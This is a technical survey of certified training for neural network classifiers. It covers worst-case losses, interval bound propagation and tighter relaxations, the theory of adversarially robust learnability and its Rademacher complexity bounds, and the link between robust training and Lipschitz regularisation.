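# The hypothesis class of certified training: which functions are searched when a worst-case loss is minimised

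## What certified training minimises, and what "the class it searches" can mean

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can afterwards prove their predictions stable under small changes to the input. It addresses a weakness of ordinary image classifiers, which can give the wrong class with high confidence after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Ordinary training reduces a network's loss, a number that grows as the output gets more wrong, only at the training inputs. Certified training, in its original form, computes a limit that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere in a small region around each input, then lowers that limit.

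Both kinds of training can start from the same architecture and still produce very different networks. Those from certified training are easier to verify, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that they generally do far worse on unaltered inputs. If the architecture can compute a more accurate function, which functions was certified training in effect choosing among? This set of functions is usually called the effective hypothesis class, but people use the term in several ways, and what can be proved or measured depends on which meaning they intend.

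### From the average loss to the worst-case loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns one score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The architecture fixes the layers but not the weights θ. The predictor class is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute with some setting of θ. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) calls this set representational capacity. The set is very large, since networks with enough neurons can represent arbitrarily complex functions.

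Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard recipe, picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

For classification, L is usually the cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_y)), where z_y is the logit of the correct class and j runs over the wrong classes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the classical question about this set-up, which is how large the sample must be for ERM to come close to the best predictor in the class. In that question, the class is fixed and only the sample varies.

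ERM says nothing about how the network behaves around the training points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore changed the objective. They first fix a set of allowed perturbations, usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. With ε = 8/255, a common setting for small colour images, each colour value may move by eight of its 255 steps. Each example then counts with the largest loss that occurs anywhere in its ball:

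minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(f(x′; θ), yᵢ), where x′ ranges over the ball around xᵢ

This maximum is the worst-case loss. A value below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, because the cross-entropy can be that low only if the correct logit is larger than every wrong one.

The worst-case loss is hard to compute. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, an activation that returns max(0, z), so each neuron is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a linear function and easy to maximise. But if k neurons can switch within the ball, there may be as many as 2^k patterns to check. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, which rules out an algorithm that is efficient in every case unless P = NP. The hardness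 comes from the ReLUs. With only identity neurons, which return their input unchanged, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly. The proof also uses the fact that two ReLUs can replace any identity neuron, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so a hardness result for networks that mix the two kinds also holds for networks whose hidden neurons are all ReLUs.

### A bound from below and a bound from above

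Training must use an estimate of the worst-case loss. Adversarial training searches the ball for an input with high loss and minimises the loss there, so its estimate can be too low but never too high. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss, moving back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse inputs.

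That is evidence about one kind of attack, not a proof. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give a counterexample with a handwritten digit in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. After 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst input the attack found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same ball, with ε = 0.1, found an input that the network classified as a "two".

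Certified training approaches the maximum from the other side. Suppose that some method supplies a lower and an upper bound for every logit, valid over the whole ball. Gowal and colleagues set the correct logit to its lower bound and all the wrong ones to their upper bounds, and put these pessimistic values into the cross-entropy. Since the cross-entropy rises with the wrong logits and falls with the correct one, the result can never be below the true worst-case loss. A bound with this property is sound. The three quantities stand in a fixed order:

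loss at the attack's input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

If the certified loss of an example is below ln 2, the network is provably robust on that example. If it is above ln 2, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose.

Some recent methods minimise unsound losses, which may fall below the true worst case. SABR runs an attack, then bounds the loss only over a smaller box around the input that the attack found. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes losses that range from the adversarial loss to the certified loss as a weight α goes from 0 to 1. These methods are still called certified training because they use provable bounds and produce networks meant for verification. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) report in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of these methods, that the unsound losses are more effective. Any account of the class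 that such training searches therefore has to cover objectives between the adversarial and certified losses.

### Interval bound propagation

Most of these methods get their bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as central to all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

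IBP uses one rule for affine layers and another for ReLUs. Let the box of values that can enter a layer have centre c and radius r, both vectors with one entry per neuron. For an affine layer, which computes Wz + b, the output box has centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because each output is a weighted sum, which is furthest from its centre when every term shifts it in the same direction by as much as its interval allows. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of the interval [l, u] gives the output interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

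Mao, Balauca and Vechev illustrate the rules with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs range over [−1, 1]. The input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The first layer has weights (1, 1) and bias 0, so the centre becomes 0 and the radius becomes 1 + 1 = 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. The ReLU maps this to [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The last layer has weight −1 and bias 2, so the new centre is −1 + 2 = 1 and the radius remains 1. The output range is therefore [0, 2], which proves that y ≥ 0 for every input in the box.

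The range is also exact in this case, since y reaches 0 at the corner (1, 1) and 2 wherever x₁ + x₂ is zero or negative. IBP is exact here because each input enters the calculation only once. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows how repeated inputs loosen the bounds, using the expression x − x for x in [0, 1]. Its value is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1] because it treats the two terms as independent. This is common in networks, where every neuron feeds many others. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) works through a small two-class network in which the wrong logit is always at least 0.3 below the correct one, so the network is robust on the whole input box. IBP's upper bound on the wrong logit minus the correct one is +0.6,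 so IBP cannot prove that the network is robust.

### Tighter relaxations and exact verifiers

IBP is the loosest of several common relaxations. A relaxation replaces the set of outputs a network can produce on an input region with a simpler set that contains it. The main relaxations differ in how they treat a ReLU that may be on or off. A single neuron, y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], is enough to compare them.

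IBP keeps only 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, whatever x is, which allows a rectangle of area 2 in the plane of x and y. DeepPoly and CROWN, two names for mathematically identical methods, keep one sloping upper bound, y ≤ (x + 1)/2, and one lower bound, either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. This reduces the area to 1 and preserves part of the link between input and output. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower bounds and reduces the area to 1/2, the smallest possible for a convex set that treats the neuron by itself. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several activations jointly, so they can exclude combinations of values that are possible for each neuron separately but never occur together. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) define these methods in one framework in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, and Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) note in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural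 Network Certification* that all of them except IBP treat affine layers exactly. The number of constraints in the triangle relaxation can grow exponentially with depth, and multi-neuron relaxations require considerably more computation still.

The final proof often uses a different bound from the one used in training. After training, researchers commonly run an exact verifier such as MN-BaB, which uses branch and bound. When a relaxation is too loose to decide a case, the verifier splits the case into easier ones and bounds each separately. Given enough time, it can decide every case. Researchers then report natural accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which the verifier proves the classification correct over the whole ball.

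The requirement of "enough time" matters in practice. In the *CTBENCH* experiments, the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. For the adversarially trained networks, it certified none of the first ten images it tried, although these networks withstood strong attacks on a large share of the test set. Whether robustness can be certified therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as on the network.

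### One function, many networks

Two networks that compute the same function have the same training loss under ERM and the same exact worst-case loss, because both losses depend only on the networks' outputs. Their certified losses can differ, because IBP computes bounds layer by layer from the weights.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev show this with a ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 afterwards. They draw two ReLU networks that compute it exactly. On the interval [0, 1], IBP gives the output range [0, 3/2] for one and the correct range [0, 1] for the other.

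The effect is easy to reproduce by hand. The ramp can be written as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) or in the nested form ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). Let x range over [0, 2], where the true output range is [0, 1]. In the sum, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so IBP returns [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. In the nested form, the inner ReLU gives [0, 2], subtracting it from 1 gives [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU cuts this to the exact range, [0, 1]. On the smaller interval [0, 1], IBP gives exact bounds for both forms. Whether an analysis is precise, meaning that its output bounds equal the true output range, therefore depends on both the network and the input region.

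Certified training therefore searches over networks rather than functions. Among the weight settings that compute a good function, the loss is lower for those with tight bounds. An architecture may be able to express a function even though every network of that architecture that computes it has poor bounds. "The class of functions that certified training searches" is shorthand for the functions computed by some set of networks, and the phrase is exact only once that set is specified.

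### Four objects that could be the class

One possible meaning of "the class it searches" is the loss class, which contains, for each predictor, the function that maps an example to its training loss. Replacing the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss changes every function in this class but removes no predictor. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) proves that the worst-case loss class can have an arbitrarily large VC dimension even when the class of predictors has a VC dimension of at most 1.

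A second candidate is a class of smooth functions. If small input changes must not alter the prediction, it seems natural for training to favour functions that change slowly. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest C for which |f(x) − f(x′)| is never more than C times the distance between x and x′. This constant describes a function without reference to any bounding method.

The certifiable set is closer to what the training computes. It contains the networks whose worst-case behaviour a given method can prove on stated input regions. Baader, Müller and colleagues use a strict version, which requires precise bounds on every box in the input space. The version used in practice only requires the verifier to prove the correct class on the balls around most data points, even if the bounds are quite loose. The toy network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) meets the strict requirement. The ramp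 written as a sum does not, though it may well meet the practical one.

The last candidate, the reached set, consists of the networks that a given training procedure returns. Arpit and colleagues formalised a version of it as effective capacity, the set of all hypotheses that a procedure can reach on at least one dataset. The procedure includes the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. For ordinary training, this definition does not narrow the class much, because networks can fit even random labels. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) proposes keeping only hypotheses that training is reasonably likely to return for a particular data distribution. This reached set need not resemble the certifiable set. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) observe that the certified robustness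 obtained in practice is far from the theoretical limit.

None of the training objectives excludes any network. The certified loss is finite for every setting of the weights, so a network with terrible bounds only gets a high loss. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard way to turn such a preference for low loss into a class. It takes any measure that assigns a number to each hypothesis and considers only the hypotheses that score at most α. The certified loss, the Lipschitz constant and the tightness of the IBP bounds could all serve as the measure. The class grows or shrinks with α, so a claim about it means little without the value of α for the networks that training returns.

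### When a characterisation is usable

Three requirements help to judge whether a definition of the effective class is useful. The first is that it should be possible to check whether a given trained network belongs to the class. This is hard for the reached set, where the obvious test is to rerun the training and see what it produces. It is also hard for the strict version of the certifiable set, because the true output range of a ReLU network is intractable to compute, and without it nobody can say in general how loose the IBP bounds are.

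A usable characterisation should also predict natural and certified accuracy. Results from Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this will be hard. They tuned several methods across the whole trade-off between the two accuracies and found that it depends on complex interactions among many training settings. One architecture at one ε yields a front of networks, some with higher natural accuracy and others with higher certified accuracy, so a class that depends only on the architecture and ε can at best mark the limits of that front.

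The third demand is a generalisation bound, a guarantee on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. Neyshabur and colleagues set two conditions for a complexity measure to explain this gap. A low value must be sufficient to ensure generalisation, and networks trained in practice must have low values. Many measures meet only one of these conditions. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) lists seven requirements for a good theory, the first being that the predicted error scale correctly with the complexity of the data. Zhang and Louis (2025) found in *Position* that a small change of learning rate or optimiser can reverse the trend of a widely used measure while the network performs almost as before. No characterisation of ordinary training comfortably meets all these demands, so certified training should not be required to have a perfect one.

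Every candidate has to pass an easy check at ε = 0, where the ball shrinks to a single point and the IBP radius is zero in every layer. The bounds then equal the logits, and the adversarial, worst-case and certified losses all become the ordinary loss. IBP is precise for every network, whatever its weights, and robustness gives no reason to prefer smooth functions. The reached set also becomes that of ERM, provided that the rest of the procedure is the same, since certified training often comes with its own initialisation and regularisation. Gowal and colleagues use this limit in training by starting at ε = 0 and slowly raising ε to its target, so that each run begins as ERM.

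## First view: the predictors stay the same and the class of losses changes

A learning theorist can object that certified training searches the same predictor class H as ERM, since no training objective removes a member of it. What changes is the quantity that has to carry over from the training examples to new ones, which is now the average worst-case loss. Researchers call its expected value on new data the robust risk. On this view, the class to measure is the robust loss class:

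{ (x, y) → max L(h(x′), y) over x′ in the ball around x, for each h in H }

The size of this class matters because training picks the predictor with the lowest loss on the sample. The more patterns of loss the class can produce, the more likely it is that some predictor has a low training loss by luck. The usual guarantee therefore limits the gap between training loss and expected loss for all members of the class at once.

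### The loss class can shrink, stay the same or grow

The loss class can be much smaller than H, as an extreme example shows. Let H contain every function that labels inputs + or −, and let the adversary replace any input with any other. The VC dimension of H is infinite. But if a predictor uses both labels, the adversary can always make it wrong, so its worst-case loss is 1 on every example. Only the two constant predictors do better, so the loss class contains just three functions. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning* that a single training example is then enough to choose the right constant.

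*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) replaces each predictor with a corrupted version. If the original predictor gives the same label, + or −, throughout the ball around an input, the corrupted version returns that label. If the original gives both labels in the ball, the corrupted version returns a third symbol that always counts as wrong. The ordinary risk of the corrupted predictor equals the robust risk of the original, so standard proofs apply to it. The VC dimension of the resulting loss class is the adversarial VC dimension.

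Halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, have an ordinary VC dimension of d + 1 in d dimensions. Cullina and colleagues prove that their adversarial VC dimension is also d + 1 when the adversary is limited to an ℓp ball, for every p ≥ 1 including ℓ∞. It is lower only if the adversary can move inputs without limit in some directions, and then it falls by one for each independent direction. They also construct classes for which the adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one, so H alone does not determine the size of the loss class.

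### When a robust predictor has to come from outside the class

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* constructs an H whose loss class is much larger than H itself. The construction starts with m points whose balls do not overlap, all with the true label +. H contains one predictor for each string of m bits. The predictor outputs − at one point inside each ball whose bit is 1, and + everywhere else. No two predictors share a point where they output −.

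This class has VC dimension at most 1. Labelling two points in all four ways would require one predictor that labels both points − and another that labels the first − and the second +, but at most one predictor labels any given point −. The worst-case losses, however, produce all 2^m patterns, because a predictor's worst-case loss on the i-th point is its i-th bit.

The paper next uses this richness to show that learning can fail. The construction takes 3m points and keeps only the predictors that are vulnerable on exactly m of them. Examples are drawn from only 2m of the points, and the learner isn't told which. Some predictor in the class is robust on all 2m. The learner sees m examples, so at least 2m of the 3m points remain unseen, and it cannot tell which of those could be drawn. Any predictor it returns from the class is vulnerable on m points. Even if it has seen none of those m points,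 about half of them fall among the 2m that can be drawn, so the average robust error is at least 1/4. The paper derives from this that, for some choice of the 2m points, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class, still of VC dimension at most 1, that no sample size makes robustly learnable if the learner must return a predictor from the class.

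The argument assumes proper learning, meaning that the learner returns a member of H. An improper learner may return any function. Here a majority vote of any three of the predictors solves the problem. At most one of them outputs − at any point, so the vote is the constant +, which is not in H.

The paper proves that every class H of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper method. The method fits members of H robustly to many small subsets of the training data. A boosting algorithm then selects some of these members, concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Their majority vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example, and it generalises because a small number of training examples determines it. The method can need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

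Certified training is a form of proper learning, since it returns a network of the chosen architecture. The 2019 result therefore raises the possibility that no such method can find a robust network from a sample of reasonable size, even when one exists. But the predictors in the proof make isolated mistakes at hand-picked points, and the paper leaves open whether the gap between proper and improper learning exists for any interesting class of neural networks.

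In their 2022 paper, the same three researchers define a dimension that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable for given perturbation sets. If some member of the class has zero robust risk, the number of examples needed is the dimension divided by the tolerated error, up to logarithmic factors. The dimension is defined using a graph in which each vertex is a dataset of n examples that some member of H labels robustly. An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. A point in the overlap could have come from either example, so the learner has to choose a direction for the edge, and the number of edges it directs wrongly determines its error.

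Montasser and colleagues also prove that local learners, which know the perturbation sets only around the training examples, can fail where other learners succeed. They count adversarial training as local, and certified training fits the same definition. In their proof, each positive point and its negative partner have a third point between them, and a coin flip decides which of the two the adversary can move there. A local learner has to guess for every pair it has not seen, so its average error is at least 1/6. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets needs no examples. The proof relies on sets that vary unpredictably from point to point, whereas ℓ∞ balls follow the same rule everywhere, so the result is weak evidence against adversarial or certified training in practice.

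This characterisation determines which classes are robustly learnable, but it depends only on H and the perturbation sets, so two certified training methods with the same architecture and ε get the same dimension no matter how much their bounds differ. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, note that neither the adversarial VC dimension of Cullina and colleagues nor the 2019 analysis provides a way to compute its bound for neural networks.

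### Rademacher complexity and the input dimension

Most attempts at a computable bound use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs. For a class G and a sample z₁, …, zₙ, it is

R(G) = average over σ of [ max over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A class with a single function has complexity zero. A class of zero-one losses that can produce every pattern on the sample has complexity 1/2.

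Let G be the robust loss class and suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every predictor in H satisfies

robust risk ≤ average worst-case loss on the training set + 2R(G) + 3C √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, obtained this bound by applying the classical theorem to the new loss class. Xiao and colleagues use the form above, with the factor 2. With 50,000 examples, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02, so the bound depends almost entirely on R(G). If the class can produce every pattern, 2R(G) is 1 and the bound is useless. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, so for classification these papers use the ramp loss instead. It is 1 if the correct score does not exceed the highest wrong score, and falls linearly to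 0 as the margin, the difference between the two scores, grows to a chosen value γ.

The effect of the adversary is known almost exactly for linear classifiers. Yin and colleagues consider weight vectors of ℓp norm at most W and perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball. They prove that the adversary adds at most εW d^(1−1/p)/√n to the complexity of the class, and that the resulting complexity is at least the original complexity and at least a constant times this extra term. The extra term grows as √d when p = 2, where W limits the Euclidean length of the weight vector, but does not depend on d when p = 1, where W limits the sum of the absolute weights. This is because the worst perturbation lowers the score of a linear classifier by ε times that sum, which can be √d times the Euclidean length.

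Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended this to perturbations in any ℓr ball. The power of the dimension d becomes 1 − 1/r − 1/p, and the dependence on d vanishes whenever 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. It therefore vanishes for Euclidean perturbations when the Euclidean length of the weights is limited. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it vanishes only when the ℓ1 norm of the weights is limited.

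This is compatible with the finding that halfspaces keep their VC dimension, because the two results use different measures of complexity. The VC dimension of halfspaces is d + 1 with or without an adversary, so it grows with d and does not depend on the size of the weights. Rademacher complexity can stay small in high dimensions if the weights and inputs are small, but an ℓ∞ adversary can remove that advantage.

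Yin and colleagues found a similar contrast for ReLU networks. Without an adversary, an earlier bound depends only logarithmically on the input dimension and the layer widths, once the norms of the weight matrices and the data are fixed. With an ℓ∞ adversary, they prove that the complexity is at least a constant times

r ( ‖X‖/n + ε √(d/n) )

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the sample, and r is the upper limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The comparison is inexact because the earlier bound also limits a second norm of each matrix.

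The √d also matters less for images than it appears to, because the first term contains the same factor. If the root-mean-square pixel value is s, then ‖X‖/n equals s√(d/n). The second term, which comes from the adversary, is therefore ε/s times the first, or about 6% of it when ε = 8/255 and s = 0.5. An explicit √d matters most when the norm of the inputs does not grow with their number of coordinates.

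### From one hidden layer to deep networks

A guarantee for a trained network requires an upper bound on complexity, which a lower bound cannot provide. Awasthi and colleagues proved an upper bound for the worst-case loss of networks with one hidden layer. Extending it to deeper networks was difficult because the standard proofs work layer by layer and assume that fixing the earlier layers also fixes the inputs to the next. This assumption fails under attack because the worst input depends on all the weights, so a change in the last layer can change the input to the first.

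Xiao and colleagues solved this with what they call an intermediate adversarial example. Suppose network A has a higher worst-case loss than network B on some training example. At A's worst input, A's loss equals its worst-case loss, and B's loss is at most its own worst-case loss. The two worst-case losses therefore differ by no more than the ordinary losses at that input, which are close if A and B have similar weights.

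This makes it possible to cover the whole class with a finite grid of weight settings, such that every network has a worst-case loss close to that of some network on the grid. The number of grid points then gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity. For l layers of width at most h, it is of the order

(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁ ⋯ M_l / √n

where B is the largest norm of a training input and M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of its summed squared weights. This form holds for ℓp perturbations with p ≤ 2. For ℓ∞ perturbations there is an additional factor √d, and B becomes the largest absolute pixel value. In the case of one hidden layer, the new bound improves on that of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of √(log n).

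Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε) M₁ ⋯ M_l / √n, using a particular dataset and identity activations. The product of norms is therefore unavoidable for the class as a whole, but the factors for width and depth may be artifacts of the proof.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation of worst-case loss partly to terms in their bound that do not depend on the training algorithm, which are larger with an adversary than without. But if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, raising ε from 0 to 8/255 increases B + ε by only 3%. The rest of the increase comes mainly from the factor h, which is absent from the bound they use for the ordinary loss and from their lower bound. Comparing two upper bounds, one of which may be loose by a factor of h, gives poor evidence of the size of the real effect.

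### What a sound bound adds

These results all concern the exact worst-case loss, but certified training minimises a certified loss, which depends on the weights as well as on the function they define. The matching loss class therefore contains one certified loss for each weight setting.

Soundness links this class to the robust risk in two steps. Since the certified loss is never below the worst-case loss, the same holds for their expected values. The theorem above then applies to the class of certified losses, here called K:

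robust risk ≤ expected certified loss ≤ average certified loss on the training set + 2R(K) + 3C √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The second step requires the loss to have an upper limit C. Capping both losses at C is enough and preserves the order between them. The first step also requires the bound to be sound on new inputs, and IBP's bound is sound there because its rules are valid on any box.

Two earlier papers contain results of this kind. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*, unravel the network into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The adversary may perturb each copy differently, which gives it at least as much power as it has against the original network, so the risk of the tree is an upper bound on the robust risk of the network. IBP is loose in the same way, because it also treats repeated uses of one quantity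 as independent. The adversary adds a term of order 1/√n to the resulting bound, and setting ε = 0 essentially recovers known bounds for ordinary training.

Yin and colleagues use a relaxation based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that their surrogate loss is never below the robust error, and they bound its complexity. If the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer is at most b₁, and a norm of the second layer is at most b₂, the adversary adds 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) to the bound. This term does not depend explicitly on the dimension d because, as with linear classifiers, the absolute weights are limited.

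The two-step argument bounds the robust risk, and a user needs such a bound to know how a network will behave under attack. Xiao and colleagues object that surrogate losses cannot bound the robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between the robust risk and the average worst-case loss on the training set, and they are right that R(K) alone does not bound it. Awasthi and colleagues likewise warn that bounds on a surrogate may not lead to meaningful guarantees for the original loss. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues write out the same two-step argument for the tree transformation and complain, among other things, that its training term differs from the objective of practical adversarial training. This complaint does not apply to certified training with IBP, because the average certified loss is the objective.

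The chain even gives a bound on the gap, if an extra term is allowed. Subtracting the average worst-case loss on the training set from both ends yields

robust generalisation gap ≤ average looseness on the training set + 2R(K) + 3C √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where the looseness of an example is its certified loss minus its worst-case loss. Suppose that the average certified loss is 0.4, the average worst-case loss is 0.1, and the last two terms add up to 0.1. The robust risk is then at most 0.5 and the gap at most 0.4. The certified loss minus the loss found by an attack is a computable upper bound on the looseness. More data shrinks the last term, and usually R(K) too, but it does not make the relaxation any tighter. The bound on the gap is therefore useful only if the bounds on the network are tight.

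The first step fails for the unsound losses that some recent methods minimise. The guarantee can still apply to the trained network because it holds for all weight settings at once. One can therefore train with any objective and then compute a sound loss on the training set, though that loss may not be low.

### Whether the bounds are informative for trained networks

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. Xiao and colleagues report bounds above 10⁹ for VGG networks, which are deep image classifiers, trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Their bound falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images. With the same weight norms and margin, reducing a bound of 10⁹ to 1 would take 10¹⁸ times as many images as the 50,000 in the training set.

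The bound is large mainly because it includes the product of the layer norms, which multiplies many moderately large numbers together. Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce this product with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The smallest norm term they obtained was about 6 × 10¹², compared with 1.9 × 10¹² for ordinary training, and too strong a penalty stopped the network from learning at all. They consider the excessive size of norm-based bounds an open problem for ordinary training as well. They do find that adversarially trained networks have larger norms relative to their margins than ordinarily trained networks, and also generalise worse. Their calculations cover only ordinary and adversarial training, so they do not show how large the bound would be for networks trained with IBP.

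A much simpler argument bounds the robust error of a single trained network, using 10,000 test images that played no part in training. A sound verifier fails to prove the correct class for some fraction of these images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, the robust error on new data exceeds this fraction by more than 0.015 with a probability of at most 1%. The bound does not depend on the complexity of the class, because the network was fixed before anyone looked at the test images. Like the chain above, it requires the verifier to be sound, but it does not explain why training produced a network with that error.

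## Second view: the search is confined to smooth functions

Minimising a worst-case loss can also look like ordinary fitting with a penalty on sensitivity. The effective class would then consist of functions with a small Lipschitz constant. For linear classifiers, a short calculation shows how far this is true.

### The penalty in the linear case

Suppose a classifier predicts the label of x as the sign of w·x, and the true label y is +1 or −1. The margin, y w·x, is positive when the prediction is correct. Let φ be any loss that falls as the margin grows, such as the logistic loss φ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is the two-class form of the cross-entropy.

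A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ. If each coordinate can move by at most ε, the adversary does the most damage by moving all of them the full distance in whichever direction lowers the margin. Coordinate i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin, and all of them together take off ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Since φ is decreasing, the worst-case loss is

max φ(y w·(x + δ)) = φ(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁)

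For example, let w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.2. The margin is 3 − 1 = 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 4, so the adversary can lower the margin by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, to 1.2. It does this by moving x to (0.8, 1.2), where the margin is 3 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 1.2.

IBP gives the same number, because its radius for an affine layer is also ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The certified loss of a linear classifier therefore equals its worst-case loss. The norm ‖w‖₁, which also appeared in the complexity bounds for linear classes, is the Lipschitz constant of w·x for ℓ∞ distances, so the adversary reduces every margin by ε times the Lipschitz constant.

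This subtraction takes place inside the loss, whereas ordinary regularisation adds a multiple of a norm outside it. Under the logistic loss, lowering the margin from 2 to 1.2 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.263. The same reduction of 0.8 raises the loss by less than 0.0001 for an example with a margin of 10, and by 0.73 for a misclassified example with a margin of −2. The penalty therefore acts mainly on examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

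The penalty does not keep the weights small either. Doubling w to (6, −2) doubles the margin to 4 and the subtracted term to 1.6, so the worst-case margin doubles too, to 2.4, and the loss falls. If some w classifies every training example correctly over its whole perturbation ball, the loss keeps falling towards zero as w is scaled up, so the weights never settle within a fixed norm bound. The objective favours a large margin relative to ‖w‖₁, and so favours some directions of w over others.

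A true norm penalty appears if the adversary has a single budget for the whole training set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, study linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). Their adversary can divide its perturbations among the examples as it likes, provided that their sizes add up to at most c. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, the worst-case total loss for ℓ∞ perturbations is exactly

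Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ) + c‖w‖₁

This is because any w misclassifies at least one example, and for that example the hinge loss is linear in the margin. Using the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by c‖w‖₁. No other division of the budget raises it more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

Certified training instead gives each example its own budget. Xu and colleagues point out that if each of m examples has a budget of c, the total perturbation can reach mc, which they consider overly conservative. Their equivalence also requires data that the classifier cannot separate. Some kernel methods implicitly map the inputs to a space where every training set is separable. In that case, the regularised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Large neural networks can fit their training sets completely, so they are closer to the separable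 case.

Researchers can also penalise the Lipschitz constant explicitly. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, do this for regression with one hidden layer by adding a multiple of the square of an upper bound on the constant to the squared error. The problem becomes convex if they fix the output weights and which neurons are on for each training example, so they can start from a trained network and be sure of ending with one whose objective is no higher. A larger bound always increases the penalty, however well the network fits, whereas in certified training steepness adds little to the loss once the margins are large enough.

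### The perimeter of the decision boundary

For nonlinear networks, a common approximation treats the loss as linear near x when ε is small. The worst case then adds about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This term penalises steepness at the training points, and the approximation is accurate only while the loss stays close to linear across the ball.

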